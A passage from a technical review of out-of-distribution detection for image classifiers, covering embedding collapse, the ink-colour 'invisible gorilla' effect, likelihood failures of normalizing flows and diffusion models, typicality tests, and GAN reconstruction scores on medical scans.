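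Its remedy is to train the classifier with help from a teacher, a frozen DINOv2 encoder that has seen a wide range of images. The method first computes the teacher's average embedding for each class and removes the directions that separate these averages. What remains describes how images vary within classes, including style and acquisition. An extra output layer on the classifier then has to predict this remainder from the classifier's own embedding, which forces the embedding to retain the information. The training loss is

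cross-entropy + λ(1 − cosine similarity between prediction and remainder)

with λ set to 1. After training, the teacher and the extra layer are no longer needed, so the classifier runs as fast as before. The effective rank for colon tissue rose from 5.2 to 12.1, and for photographs of yoga poses from 4.5 to 47.0.

The paper reverses the definition of FPR95 used so far. Here it is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of novel ones, averaged over the eight collections. Each pair of figures below is for a ResNet-50 before and after training with the teacher. The ViM score combines the logits with the part of the embedding outside its main directions.

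| Novelty score | Images from another domain | Unseen classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 25.6% → 13.9% | 70.1% → 59.1% |
| ViM | 26.4% → 15.7% | 70.1% → 60.7% |
| Softmax confidence | 51.3% → 42.2% | 73.0% → 66.7% |

The teacher nearly halves the false alarms for foreign images. When the detector is set to catch 95% of images from unseen classes, which correspond to the unlisted disease, it still flags more than half of the familiar images. Classification accuracy mostly stayed within 0.1 percentage points or improved, but it fell by 4.1 points on the yoga poses. The foreign images were very different from the familiar ones. They were mainly handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and everyday photographs, with chest X-rays as an extra test, so the results give little evidence about subtle changes such as a new scanner.

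### The colour of ink

A detector can miss an unfamiliar object even when the embedding retains the relevant information. Doctors sometimes mark a lesion with ink before photographing it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that the colour of the ink affects whether detectors flag the image. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to see someone in a black gorilla suit walk through the scene.

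Researchers trained classifiers to separate malignant from benign lesions on 25,266 ISIC images without ink, rulers or colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors on images with ink or charts, grouped by the colour of the ink or chart. Detectors usually did better when the ink matched the lesion, though one might expect matching ink to be harder to spot. The Mahalanobis AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. From similar to dissimilar colours, performance dropped by an average of 7.1 percentage points for detectors that use the network's hidden features and 1.5 points for those that rely on its output or final embedding. Missing the ink matters because the classifier's accuracy was about 20 points lower on images with purple ink than on familiar images, and 9 points lower with black ink.

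Images with different inks could differ in other ways, so Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the charts digitally. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave charts of other colours the average colour of a lesion. Most detectors still did better on the lesion-coloured charts. In a separate experiment on chest X-rays, they trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright region, and then added small squares to the test images. The average AUROC for detecting the squares was 6.3% lower for dark squares than for bright ones. After the team darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the classifiers, the AUROC was instead 4.3% lower for bright squares than for dark ones. This reversal is the best evidence for the effect, because the squares were the same and only the classifier's target had changed.

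The proposed explanation is that the embedding still encodes colour, but the directions that separate similar from dissimilar colours tend to be ones along which familiar images already vary a lot (rank correlation 0.47). Mahalanobis distance gives such directions little weight, so a large change of colour may add little to the novelty score. This is almost the opposite of domain-sensitivity collapse. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several detectors. These directions were chosen using the charts and tested on the ink, so the correction carried over to a different object. Varying the colours of the training images was less reliable. Strong variation narrowed the gap for some detectors, widened it for others, and reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

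One weakness of the ink comparison is that only 22 images contained red ink alone and 22 contained green ink alone, against 1,481 with purple and 839 with black. The supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* reports a significant difference between red and green (p = 3.28 × 10⁻⁶), but the test compares 25 trained networks on the same few images. It shows that the difference doesn't depend on one lucky training run, but not that these 22 red markings are typical. The result also depends on the layer, since red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black at some layers of the network. A study of a single layer could therefore have missed the effect.

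### Objectives that have to distinguish images

Contrastive training encourages an encoder to keep more directions. Its loss is a softmax over images, so every other image in the batch acts as a separate wrong answer. The same calculation as before shows that the loss pushes an embedding towards its partner and away from the other images. Cross-entropy with two classes can push along only one direction, while a contrastive batch of 256 images can supply hundreds. Two melanomas must also get different embeddings, so the encoder has to record details that distinguish them.

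Self-distillation doesn't compare images directly, but its normalisation still forces the outputs to vary between images, which again favours an embedding with many directions.

Neither contrastive training nor cross-entropy preserves all the information in an image. SimCLR trains the encoder to match recoloured copies of the same image, which discourages it from encoding colour, but a detector might need colour to identify ink. If every training image comes from the same scanner, contrastive training gives the encoder no more incentive than cross-entropy does to encode what those images have in common. The range of training images may therefore matter as much as the loss.

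Adding class labels to contrastive training can undo its advantage. Yang, Kar and colleagues tested supervised contrastive training, which pulls together all images of a class instead of only the copies of one image. With Mahalanobis distance, the resulting model wrongly flagged 32.0% of familiar images in the test on other domains, against 25.6% for cross-entropy. In the test on unseen classes from the same domain, it wrongly flagged 80.8%, against 70.1% for cross-entropy. A nearest-neighbour score did somewhat better on unseen classes with supervised contrastive training, so the harm also depends on the score.

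*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared cross-entropy with three other supervised objectives. Prototype loss learns a central point for each class and pulls images towards the point for their class. Triplet loss requires an image to be further from an image of a different class than from one of its own class, by a fixed margin. Average-precision loss rewards the network for ranking images of a class above all others. The study trained a ResNet-18 five times with each objective on each of three collections of everyday images, with 10, 100 and 200 classes. The table below gives AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD images, with classification accuracy in brackets, all in percent.

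| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.2 / 91.0 (95.0) | 80.9 / 80.5 (77.1) | 83.5 / 91.2 (86.7) |
| Prototype | 87.9 / 91.3 (95.1) | 80.0 / 79.9 (78.2) | 80.8 / 89.7 (86.1) |
| Triplet | 88.9 / 92.3 (93.6) | 77.0 / 80.5 (69.0) | 74.4 / 84.7 (68.1) |
| Average precision | 88.8 / 92.3 (94.9) | 79.3 / 77.7 (77.2) | 82.5 / 90.5 (86.7) |

With ten classes, triplet and average-precision training are slightly better for detection. Cross-entropy is the most consistent overall, and triplet training does badly with 200 classes, perhaps because useful triplets become harder to find. Excluding triplet training, the objectives differ by less than three points on near-OOD images from any one collection. Small differences are expected, since all four objectives learn from the same class labels and none rewards the encoder for recording anything else.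 Genç and colleagues also paired each objective with a score that suited it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. They used the distance to the nearest training image for triplet training and scores based on class probabilities for the others.

### The case against supervised classifiers

Li and colleagues conclude from failures like these that a supervised classifier is the wrong basis for OOD detection. In their example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that the network uses to distinguish cats from dogs, the network may confidently label it a cat or a dog. Better scoring can't fix this if the network never learned a feature that separates airplanes from cats and dogs.

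*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that common detection scores don't measure whether an image comes from another distribution. A distance score measures whether the image's features are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the model is unsure which label to choose. The answers to these three questions can differ. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and its embeddings of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis AUROC was 53.7%, close to chance.

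Li and colleagues attribute detection errors on ImageNet models mainly to information the embedding lacks and to irrelevant directions in it. To estimate the error from missing information, they trained a linear classifier on embeddings of both familiar and OOD images, which a real detector could never do, and counted the remaining error as irreducible. To estimate the error from irrelevant directions, they used the OOD images to select the most useful directions for the Mahalanobis distance. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped with one kind of OOD image made detection worse for others, so nobody could choose them without knowing which kind would appear.

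Calling this result "irreducible" is a strong claim, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find. Its error may therefore exaggerate how much information is missing. A faulty benchmark can also produce a poor result. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test whose OOD images included a class the network had been trained on. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

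Li and colleagues also examined several popular fixes. One is to add an "anything else" class with its own training examples. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another fix, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers. It improved detection on most of the tests with unseen classes, but accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by more than 10%. That would make it a poor choice for a hospital that also wants its classifier to work on images from a new scanner.

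### Wide pretraining as a reply

The airplane example depends on the encoder being trained only on cats and dogs. An encoder pretrained on a huge variety of images, including airplanes, probably already has features that separate airplanes from pets, and a detector can use them even if the final classifier has only two classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* acknowledges that wide pretraining generally helps, but argues that the improvement is slow and incomplete. With the largest DINOv2 encoder, more than 5% of error remained irreducible on a difficult test of unseen ImageNet classes, and the best detector still performed worse than the linear classifier trained with the OOD images.

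A sharper test of the reply comes from the teacher in the domain-collapse study, the frozen DINOv2 encoder. Yang, Kar and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance directly to its embeddings. At a threshold that caught 95% of images from other domains, this method wrongly flagged 1.1% of familiar images, compared with 25.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Pretraining had supplied almost all of the missing directions. But at a threshold that caught 95% of images from unseen classes in the same domain, it wrongly flagged 81.2% of familiar images, worse than the ResNet-50's 70.1%.

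The reply therefore works for the airplane but largely fails for the unlisted disease, at least with this score. The encoder may still record the relevant details. A general-purpose embedding records many ways tissue images can differ, and a new disease may change only a few of them, so a distance summed over all directions can hide the difference. Li and colleagues found something similar for vision transformers trained on ImageNet, where irrelevant directions explained nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the best achievable result. Wider pretraining adds directions, but it doesn't identify which ones matter for a disease the detector has no examples of.

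Fine-tuning can also take away what pretraining supplied. When Yang, Kar and colleagues trained the same kind of DINOv2 encoder further on the single-domain collections with cross-entropy, its effective rank declined during training. In the test on other domains, the fine-tuned encoder wrongly flagged 22.3% of familiar images, compared with 1.1% for the frozen encoder. In the test on unseen classes, fine-tuning lowered that share from 81.2% to 68.3%. A hospital that fine-tunes a pretrained encoder for diagnosis could therefore keep the original, frozen copy to screen for images from other domains, though it would have to run a second network.

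## What does a generative model notice, and why can its likelihood mislead?

Unlike a classifier, a generative model has to account for every pixel, so a bright blue lesion should get an unusual score even if colour doesn't affect the diagnosis. Such a model offers three possible signs of novelty: the likelihood, which is the density p(x) that the model assigns to the image; the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the image and the model's copy of it; and the position of the latent code, the embedding that a decoder turns back into an image. All three can fail. Surprisingly, many models assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

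### What a variational autoencoder keeps

A VAE's encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each entry of the code, and the decoder works from a random draw. If the decoder treats its pixel errors as Gaussian with variance σ², the two parts of the training objective are

log p(x | z) = −‖x − x̂‖² / 2σ² + constant

KL = ½ Σ (μ² + s² − 1 − log s²)

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first part penalises squared pixel error. The second part is a charge for information. An entry with μ = 0 and s = 1 costs nothing, but it is the same for every image and tells the decoder nothing. An entry with μ = 2 and s = 0.1 costs 3.8 nats, where a nat is a unit of log-probability based on natural logarithms.

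Suppose an image has 256 × 256 pixels and σ² is 1. A tint changes every pixel by 0.1. Leaving it out of the reconstruction would add 655 to the squared error, so encoding it gains 328 nats and uses only 3.8. A small dark spot changes 25 pixels by 0.5. Encoding the spot gains only 3.1 nats, which is less than it uses. The code is therefore more likely to include features that cover many pixels, such as brightness, colour and the outline of the body, than small details that might decide a diagnosis. This helps explain why VAE reconstructions tend to be blurry. *Deep Generative Models in the Real-World* (Chen, Pawlowski and colleagues, 2018) traces this problem through several earlier studies.

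The position of an image's code is often a weak sign of novelty. Training pulls the codes of familiar images towards a standard Gaussian, but nothing in the objective pushes the codes of unfamiliar images away from it. An unfamiliar image can therefore get an ordinary code, as in the experiment with MNIST digits described earlier. Its reconstruction may still be poor, so checking the reconstruction error as well can improve detection.

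### What a masked autoencoder keeps

The usual masked autoencoder divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches, hides 147 of them, and encodes the other 49. The decoder receives the 49 embeddings and, for each hidden patch, a placeholder that marks its position. The loss is the average squared error over the hidden patches. After training, researchers usually discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

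When a masked autoencoder is trained with squared error, its best prediction for a hidden patch is the average of everything that could plausibly be there. Texture helps because it usually continues from one patch to the next, and layout helps because the visible ribs in a chest X-ray largely determine where the hidden ones are. A small nodule that lies entirely inside a hidden patch is almost impossible to predict, and a visible nodule reveals little about the patches around it. Encoding nodules therefore does little to reduce the error, although the encoder may learn any feature that happens to help predict pixels. This could be one reason why *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandraus et al., 2025) found detection much worse on masked-autoencoder embeddings than on DINO embeddings.

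### House numbers that look more likely than photographs

Unlike a VAE or a masked autoencoder, a normalizing flow computes the likelihood exactly. The flow is an invertible network f that turns an image into a code of the same size, and training makes the codes of familiar images follow a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood of an image is

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log-density of the code. The second, the volume term, measures how strongly f stretches the space around x.

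Bishop suggested in 1994 that a system should refuse to classify images with a low p(x). Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, a leading flow at the time. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and applied it to SVHN, which contains house numbers cropped from street photographs. Images in both collections have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values, so a lower figure means a more likely image.

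Glow needed an average of 3.464 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 for house numbers. This is a difference of about 3,300 bits per image, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A flow trained on FashionMNIST, which contains images of clothing, likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. Histograms showed that the whole distribution had shifted, so a few odd images could not explain the difference in averages. The failure also occurred in VAEs and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. It was present throughout Glow's training, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

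Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested another flow, RealNVP, by flagging images with low likelihood. When trained on CIFAR-10, it detected SVHN images with an AUROC of only 6.0%. Flagging high likelihoods instead would raise this to 94%, but it would lower the AUROC of a RealNVP trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10 from 98.4% to 1.6%. Choosing between the two rules therefore requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

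Newer and more powerful models can fail in the same way. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. Ding and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 and found that it also favoured SVHN. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports severe failures for a Diffusion Transformer. It also reports that, among RealNVP flows of various sizes trained on photographs of celebrities, those that fitted the familiar data better were not reliably better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

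Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term. The density of the codes was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be, but the volume term was so much higher that SVHN still got the higher likelihood. They then trained flows in which the volume term is the same for every image, and the failure persisted. They attribute it partly to the variance of the data. For example, if pixel values have a standard deviation of 2 in the familiar images and 1 in the unfamiliar ones, both with mean zero, a Gaussian model of the familiar images gives the unfamiliar values a log-density that is 0.375 nats higher on average. Over 3,072 independent values, the difference adds up to 1,152 nats. Low-contrast images can therefore score as very familiar because they are close to the average image.

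### Typicality

A distribution can have its highest density at a point where it almost never produces samples. In a standard Gaussian with d dimensions, the log-density at a distance r from the origin is −r²/2 plus a constant, and the average squared distance of a sample from the origin is d. With 3,072 dimensions, almost all samples lie within 3 units of radius √3,072 ≈ 55.4. The log-density peaks at the origin, where it is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats higher than at that radius.

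Samples rarely fall near the origin because there is so little volume there. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions reduces its volume by a factor of 2³⁰⁷², or 2,129 nats. The log-density inside the smaller ball is at most 1,536 nats higher, which is too little to offset the lost volume. The thin shell where the samples lie is the typical set. More generally, the typical set contains the points whose −log p(x) is close to its average, the entropy H.

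Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed this as the explanation for the earlier failure. Their FashionMNIST model gave an entirely black image the highest density of any input they tried, yet it never generated one. Nor did the CIFAR-10 flow generate anything resembling a house number. They suggested that a detector should flag likelihoods that are unusual in either direction, using the score

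| average of −log p(x) over a batch − H |

The team estimated H by averaging −log p(x) over the training images. It set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches of familiar images kept out of training and measuring how much their scores varied by chance.

The test can be run on a single image, but it is much more sensitive with larger batches. In the Gaussian example, −log p(x) has a standard deviation of about 39 nats for a single sample, so an image that is 40 nats too likely is unremarkable. The average of 25 samples has a standard deviation of only 8 nats, so a batch that is 40 nats too likely on average stands out. The test is therefore better suited to monitoring a stream of images than to making decisions about one patient. Kirichenko and colleagues also object that real batches seldom consist entirely of familiar or entirely of unfamiliar images.

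The typicality test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of generative model. It also can't detect unfamiliar images whose likelihoods are distributed like those of familiar ones. For example, a model of a fair die gives every face a probability of 1/6. If someone swaps in a loaded die that always lands on six, the model still gives each throw a probability of 1/6, so neither the likelihood nor the typicality test would detect the change, however large the batch of throws.

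Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved a more general version of this limitation in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. Practically any score that reduces an image to one number does no better than chance on some unfamiliar distributions, even if it uses a perfect model of the familiar data. Choosing a score therefore always involves an assumption about which unfamiliar inputs matter.

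### Typical sets or model error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject typicality as the explanation for the high likelihoods of house numbers. That explanation requires house numbers to have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, even if their total probability is tiny. They find this implausible, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from that distribution even with unlimited samples. If the true density of house numbers is zero, a perfect model would detect every one by likelihood alone, so the high likelihoods must come from errors in the model.

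Such an error can be almost invisible during training. A mixture that draws 99% of its samples from the CIFAR-10 flow and 1% from a flow trained on SVHN would lose at most 0.015 bits per CIFAR-10 image, or about 0.000005 bits per dimension, compared with the CIFAR-10 flow alone. Nalisnick and colleagues' SVHN flow encoded house numbers at 2.057 bits per dimension, so the mixture would encode them at no more than 2.059, compared with 3.464 for CIFAR-10 images. A model can therefore fit its training data extremely well and still assign much higher likelihood to house numbers than to the images it was trained to model.

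A much smaller error than this would be enough in the actual flow. It used about 1,020 more bits per house number than the flow trained on SVHN, so house numbers take up very roughly 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of its total probability, which would explain why it never generates one. Under both explanations, the model gives house numbers high density but almost no total probability. The explanations differ on whether the true distribution does too, which nobody can check directly.

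*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) developed a broader version of the typicality test that worked well in the settings where likelihood had failed. It concludes that a failure of likelihood is not clear evidence of a badly fitted model. But the success of such a test doesn't establish that the typicality explanation is right, because, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath point out, these tests may work by correcting for model error.

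They also call the choice of the typical set arbitrary. In the Gaussian example, the thin shell and a full ball of radius 58 both contain nearly all samples, but only the ball includes the origin. We therefore can't tell whether a point at the origin should count as familiar just by choosing a set that contains most of the probability.

For house numbers and photographs of animals, model error seems the more plausible explanation. This is less clear for medical images, because the distributions of images from two scanners can overlap. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath show that when distributions overlap, no detector can separate single images perfectly, even with a perfect model. An inaccurate model can also do better than a perfect one. The best detector ranks images by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the density of the familiar images and q(x) that of the unfamiliar ones, and an inaccurate model's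 density might happen to match this ranking more closely than p(x) does.

### Why neighbouring pixels matter so much

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the source of the error in the flow itself. RealNVP and Glow consist of many coupling layers. Each layer leaves some of the pixel values unchanged and uses them to compute a shift t and a scale s for the others:

y = (x + t) · exp(s)

The volume term is the sum of all the values of s, so large scales raise the likelihood. But they also push y away from zero, which lowers its Gaussian density, unless t almost cancels x. The likelihood is therefore high when the layer can predict the changed pixels from the unchanged ones. If its predictions are off by about 0.1, it can multiply the remainder by 10 without making y large, which adds 2.3 nats per value, and an error of only 0.01 allows a factor of 100, which adds 4.6 nats.

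Many of the flow's layers divide the pixels like the squares of a chessboard, so every changed pixel has unchanged neighbours. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whatever the photograph shows. The flow can learn this similarity from CIFAR-10 and apply it just as successfully to SVHN. The house numbers in SVHN are even easier to predict than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles because they have large areas of plain colour.

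To make the prediction harder, the researchers trained flows whose layers change one half of an image using the other half. A flow trained on clothing should not be able to predict the bottom of a handwritten digit from its top, and its first layer failed to do so. But the later layers reproduced the digit almost perfectly. The first layer had stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it. The flow had learned a way of passing information between layers that worked on digits as well as on clothes.

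Narrowing the networks that compute s and t limited this kind of copying. With 50 or 10 numbers at the narrowest point, a flow trained on clothing gave clothes much higher likelihoods than digits. The same change helped a flow trained on celebrity photographs, but it still gave house numbers slightly higher likelihoods than the photographs. This is good evidence that the architecture causes much of the failure, because the training data and the objective stayed the same.

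Flows can distinguish the collections if they are trained to. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of the celebrity photographs, and it separated the two clearly. House numbers, which weren't used in training, still got likelihoods similar to those of CIFAR-10, so training against one kind of unfamiliar image doesn't guarantee that a flow will detect another.

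### Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections

If the background of an image dominates its likelihood, subtracting the background's contribution should help. Ren and colleagues, whose method Kirichenko and colleagues describe, trained a second model for this purpose on altered copies of the familiar data. The score compares the two models:

S(x) = log p_background(x) − log p(x)

Suppose a familiar image has a log-likelihood of −7,000 under the main model and −7,300 under the background model. Subtracting the first from the second gives a score of −300. A plain but unfamiliar image might have log-likelihoods of −5,000 and −4,950, for a score of 50. The unfamiliar image has the higher likelihood under the main model, but the likelihood ratio correctly ranks it as more novel.

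Serrà and colleagues found that flows tend to assign higher likelihoods to simple images, and they corrected the likelihood with a measure of each image's complexity, such as the length of its compressed file. If a familiar image takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the flow and 5.5 in the compressed file, the flow uses 2 fewer bits per dimension. If an unfamiliar image takes 2.4 bits per dimension under the flow and 3.5 in the file, the difference is only 1.1, so the corrected score marks it as more novel. This is close to a likelihood ratio in which the file compressor replaces the background model, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath group the two methods together.

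A likelihood ratio is the best possible score only if its second model describes the unfamiliar images that the classifier receives. Otherwise, the correction improves detection of some inputs but worsens detection of others. In a hospital, a background model might cancel the differences in noise or colour that would reveal a new scanner or stain. The complexity correction adds little if a disease outside the classifier's classes produces images as complex as familiar ones.

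*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises the earlier corrections for reducing a whole model to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the likelihoods from all the nodes of a probabilistic circuit, a network that builds a complicated distribution out of simple ones, but it tests batches rather than single images.

Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, perturbs images before the flow processes them, with stronger perturbations for images less similar to a stored set of familiar ones. This lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar images and largely restores the expected order, in which familiar images have higher likelihoods. But the order remained correct even when the flow received meaningless noise in place of the image. The comparison with stored images therefore seems to account for much of the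 detection, and what the flow learned about familiar images may contribute little.

### The same kind of model on pixels and on embeddings

If local pixel patterns cause the failure, a density model should work better on embeddings that leave those patterns out. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP flows on embeddings from EfficientNet, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, and detection improved. Lower dimensionality alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the embeddings have 1,792 entries, more than half the 3,072 values in the original images. The table gives the AUROC of the likelihood in each case.

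| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Flow on pixels | Flow on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity photographs | 56.0% | 99.99% |
| Celebrity photographs | SVHN | 6.3% | 99.99% |
| Celebrity photographs | CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 99.99% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 99.98% |
| SVHN | Celebrity photographs | 99.0% | 100.0% |

Switching to embeddings fixes the worst failures, although 73.3% is still modest for telling house numbers from animals and vehicles. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the coupling layers use fully connected networks in the flows on embeddings and convolutional networks in the flows on pixels. EfficientNet was also trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, and the pixel flows were not.

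Ding and colleagues made a similar comparison with diffusion models, in which a network learns to estimate the direction in which a noisy sample becomes more probable. To compute a likelihood, the method follows a continuous path from the original sample to pure noise, whose density has a simple formula. It also adds up how much the surrounding space expands or contracts along the path, much like the volume term of a flow. A model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10, but the order reversed when they trained a model on embeddings from a ResNet-18 that had been trained to classify CIFAR-10. The ResNet-18 was trained on no additional photographs, so wide pretraining can't fully explain the improvement.

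In both experiments, the encoder is discriminative and only the density model is generative. The results therefore support using density models on embeddings, but they provide little evidence about embeddings from VAEs or masked autoencoders. A density model on embeddings also can't detect anything the encoder has discarded.

It is unclear how much a more accurate density model improves detection. Ding and colleagues varied the size and training of their diffusion model on DINOv2 embeddings, and the versions that fitted familiar images better also detected unfamiliar ones better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* fitted mixtures of Gaussians to ResNet-50 embeddings and found no reliable connection between fit and detection. The type of embedding may explain the difference, since Ding and colleagues' method did worse with convolutional encoders than with the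 best vision transformer.

### Reconstruction error

A reconstruction score doesn't need a likelihood, but it relies on the model failing to reproduce things that were absent from its training data. Whether it fails depends on how much information its code can hold. An autoencoder with a very large code can copy almost anything, including an unfamiliar object. If the code is very small, the autoencoder blurs familiar images too, which makes their errors hard to tell apart from those of unfamiliar images.

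Chen and colleagues tested this approach on brain MRI. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on scans of 652 healthy people, then looked for tumours in 285 patients and stroke lesions in 220. This task is to find anomalies within an image, not to detect whole images that are OOD, but it relies on the same error. The models highlighted many tumours fully or partly but did worse on strokes, which are often smaller and look more like normal tissue. Even with the best threshold, the VAE's overlap with the true tumours was only about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. A much older method, a mixture of Gaussians combined with an anatomical atlas, achieved a higher AUROC than the autoencoders for both diseases.

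A generative adversarial network (GAN) can produce sharper images. It trains a generator to make images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. In *StyleGAN2-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Imaging*, Woodland, Wood and colleagues (2023) trained a GAN called StyleGAN2 on abdominal CT scans. They collected 3,234 scans from 456 patients at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas and kept the 153,945 slices that contained the liver. They set aside 1,000 of these for testing.

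StyleGAN2 has no encoder, so the method reconstructs an image by generating one from a latent code and repeatedly adjusting the code to reduce the difference from the original. The remaining difference is the reconstruction error. The researchers measured it with the squared error and with the Wasserstein distance between the brightness values of the two images. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which one image's brightness values must change to match the other image's set of values, regardless of where they are in the image. If a bright spot moves a few pixels, the squared error rises, but the Wasserstein distance stays at zero.

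| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, Wasserstein distance | AUROC, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 99% | 90% |
| Lung | 98% | 97% |
| Head and neck | 97% | 96% |
| Cervix | 91% | 78% |
| Liver with needles | 70% | 63% |
| Liver with ascites | 66% | 50% |

The other body regions were easy to detect because the GAN reconstructed them using abdominal features. The last two rows, needles and ascites, matter more for a liver model. Doctors insert the needles into the liver during treatment, and ascites is fluid in the abdomen. An earlier model that outlines livers had failed on scans with ascites or a metal stent. The GAN couldn't reproduce needles or ascites at all, yet the scores detected them only moderately well. A needle occupies few pixels, so even a complete failure to draw it adds little to the average error over the whole body. Familiar images can also have large errors. In the worst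 reconstruction of an ordinary liver slice, the GAN failed to reproduce neighbouring organs that had unusually high contrast.

The test was small, with all 150 ascites images coming from three scans and the images of other body regions from 20 scans. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* (Woodland, Altaie and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from the same group, used ascites scans from 33 patients, and no patient appeared in more than one dataset. Its average AUROC on CT was 86%, with a standard deviation of 13 points.

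The newer study also divided each image into patches and looked at the patch with the highest error. In 81% of cases on average, that patch contained the needle, a streak caused by the needle, or the ascites. A hospital could use this to show a doctor where a flagged image is unusual, which a single likelihood can't do. The hospital would still need a way to decide which images to flag, because every image has a patch with the highest error.

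Woodland and colleagues trained a second StyleGAN2 on 112,120 chest X-rays and tested it on images with faults such as a missing lung, hidden ribs or inverted colours (the fault that had affected Mount Sinai's emergency images). The average AUROC was 82%. Squared error worked better than the Wasserstein distance on the X-rays, the reverse of the CT result, so a measure that works for one kind of scan may be a poor choice for another.

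### Detecting changes in how images look

Flows are sensitive to local pixels, which makes them unreliable for detecting new objects but could make them useful for detecting covariate shift. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* that encoders tend to remove fine detail, including the noise that distinguishes one camera or sensor from another. A flow doesn't compress the image, so it can model that noise.

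CovariateFlow first blurs an image slightly to get its coarse content, x_L, then subtracts this from the original to get the fine detail, x_H. The flow learns p(x_H | x_L), the density of the detail given the coarse content. For example, the noise in a photograph often depends on brightness, so the same amount may be normal in a bright area but unusual in a dark one. Because the flow only conditions on the coarse content, it doesn't have to determine whether the image shows a familiar object.

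CovariateFlow's novelty score combines the likelihood with a measure of typicality based on how steeply the likelihood changes around the image. The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The unfamiliar images were copies degraded by noise, blur, altered contrast and similar changes. They report that it detected these changes accurately.

A hospital would need further tests before relying on this result, because artificial damage to photographs may differ from a change of scanner. Shrinking the images before analysis, a common step in medical imaging, can also remove or alter the fine detail that the method needs. A new stain may cause a different problem because it changes the colour of large areas of tissue, so much of the shift would be in the coarse content that CovariateFlow treats as given.

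## How is an embedding turned into a novelty score?

Many methods compute a novelty score from an embedding and the classifier's outputs, and they differ mainly in which directions of the embedding they use. Some formulas below have the opposite sign from the original paper, so that a higher score always means a less familiar image.

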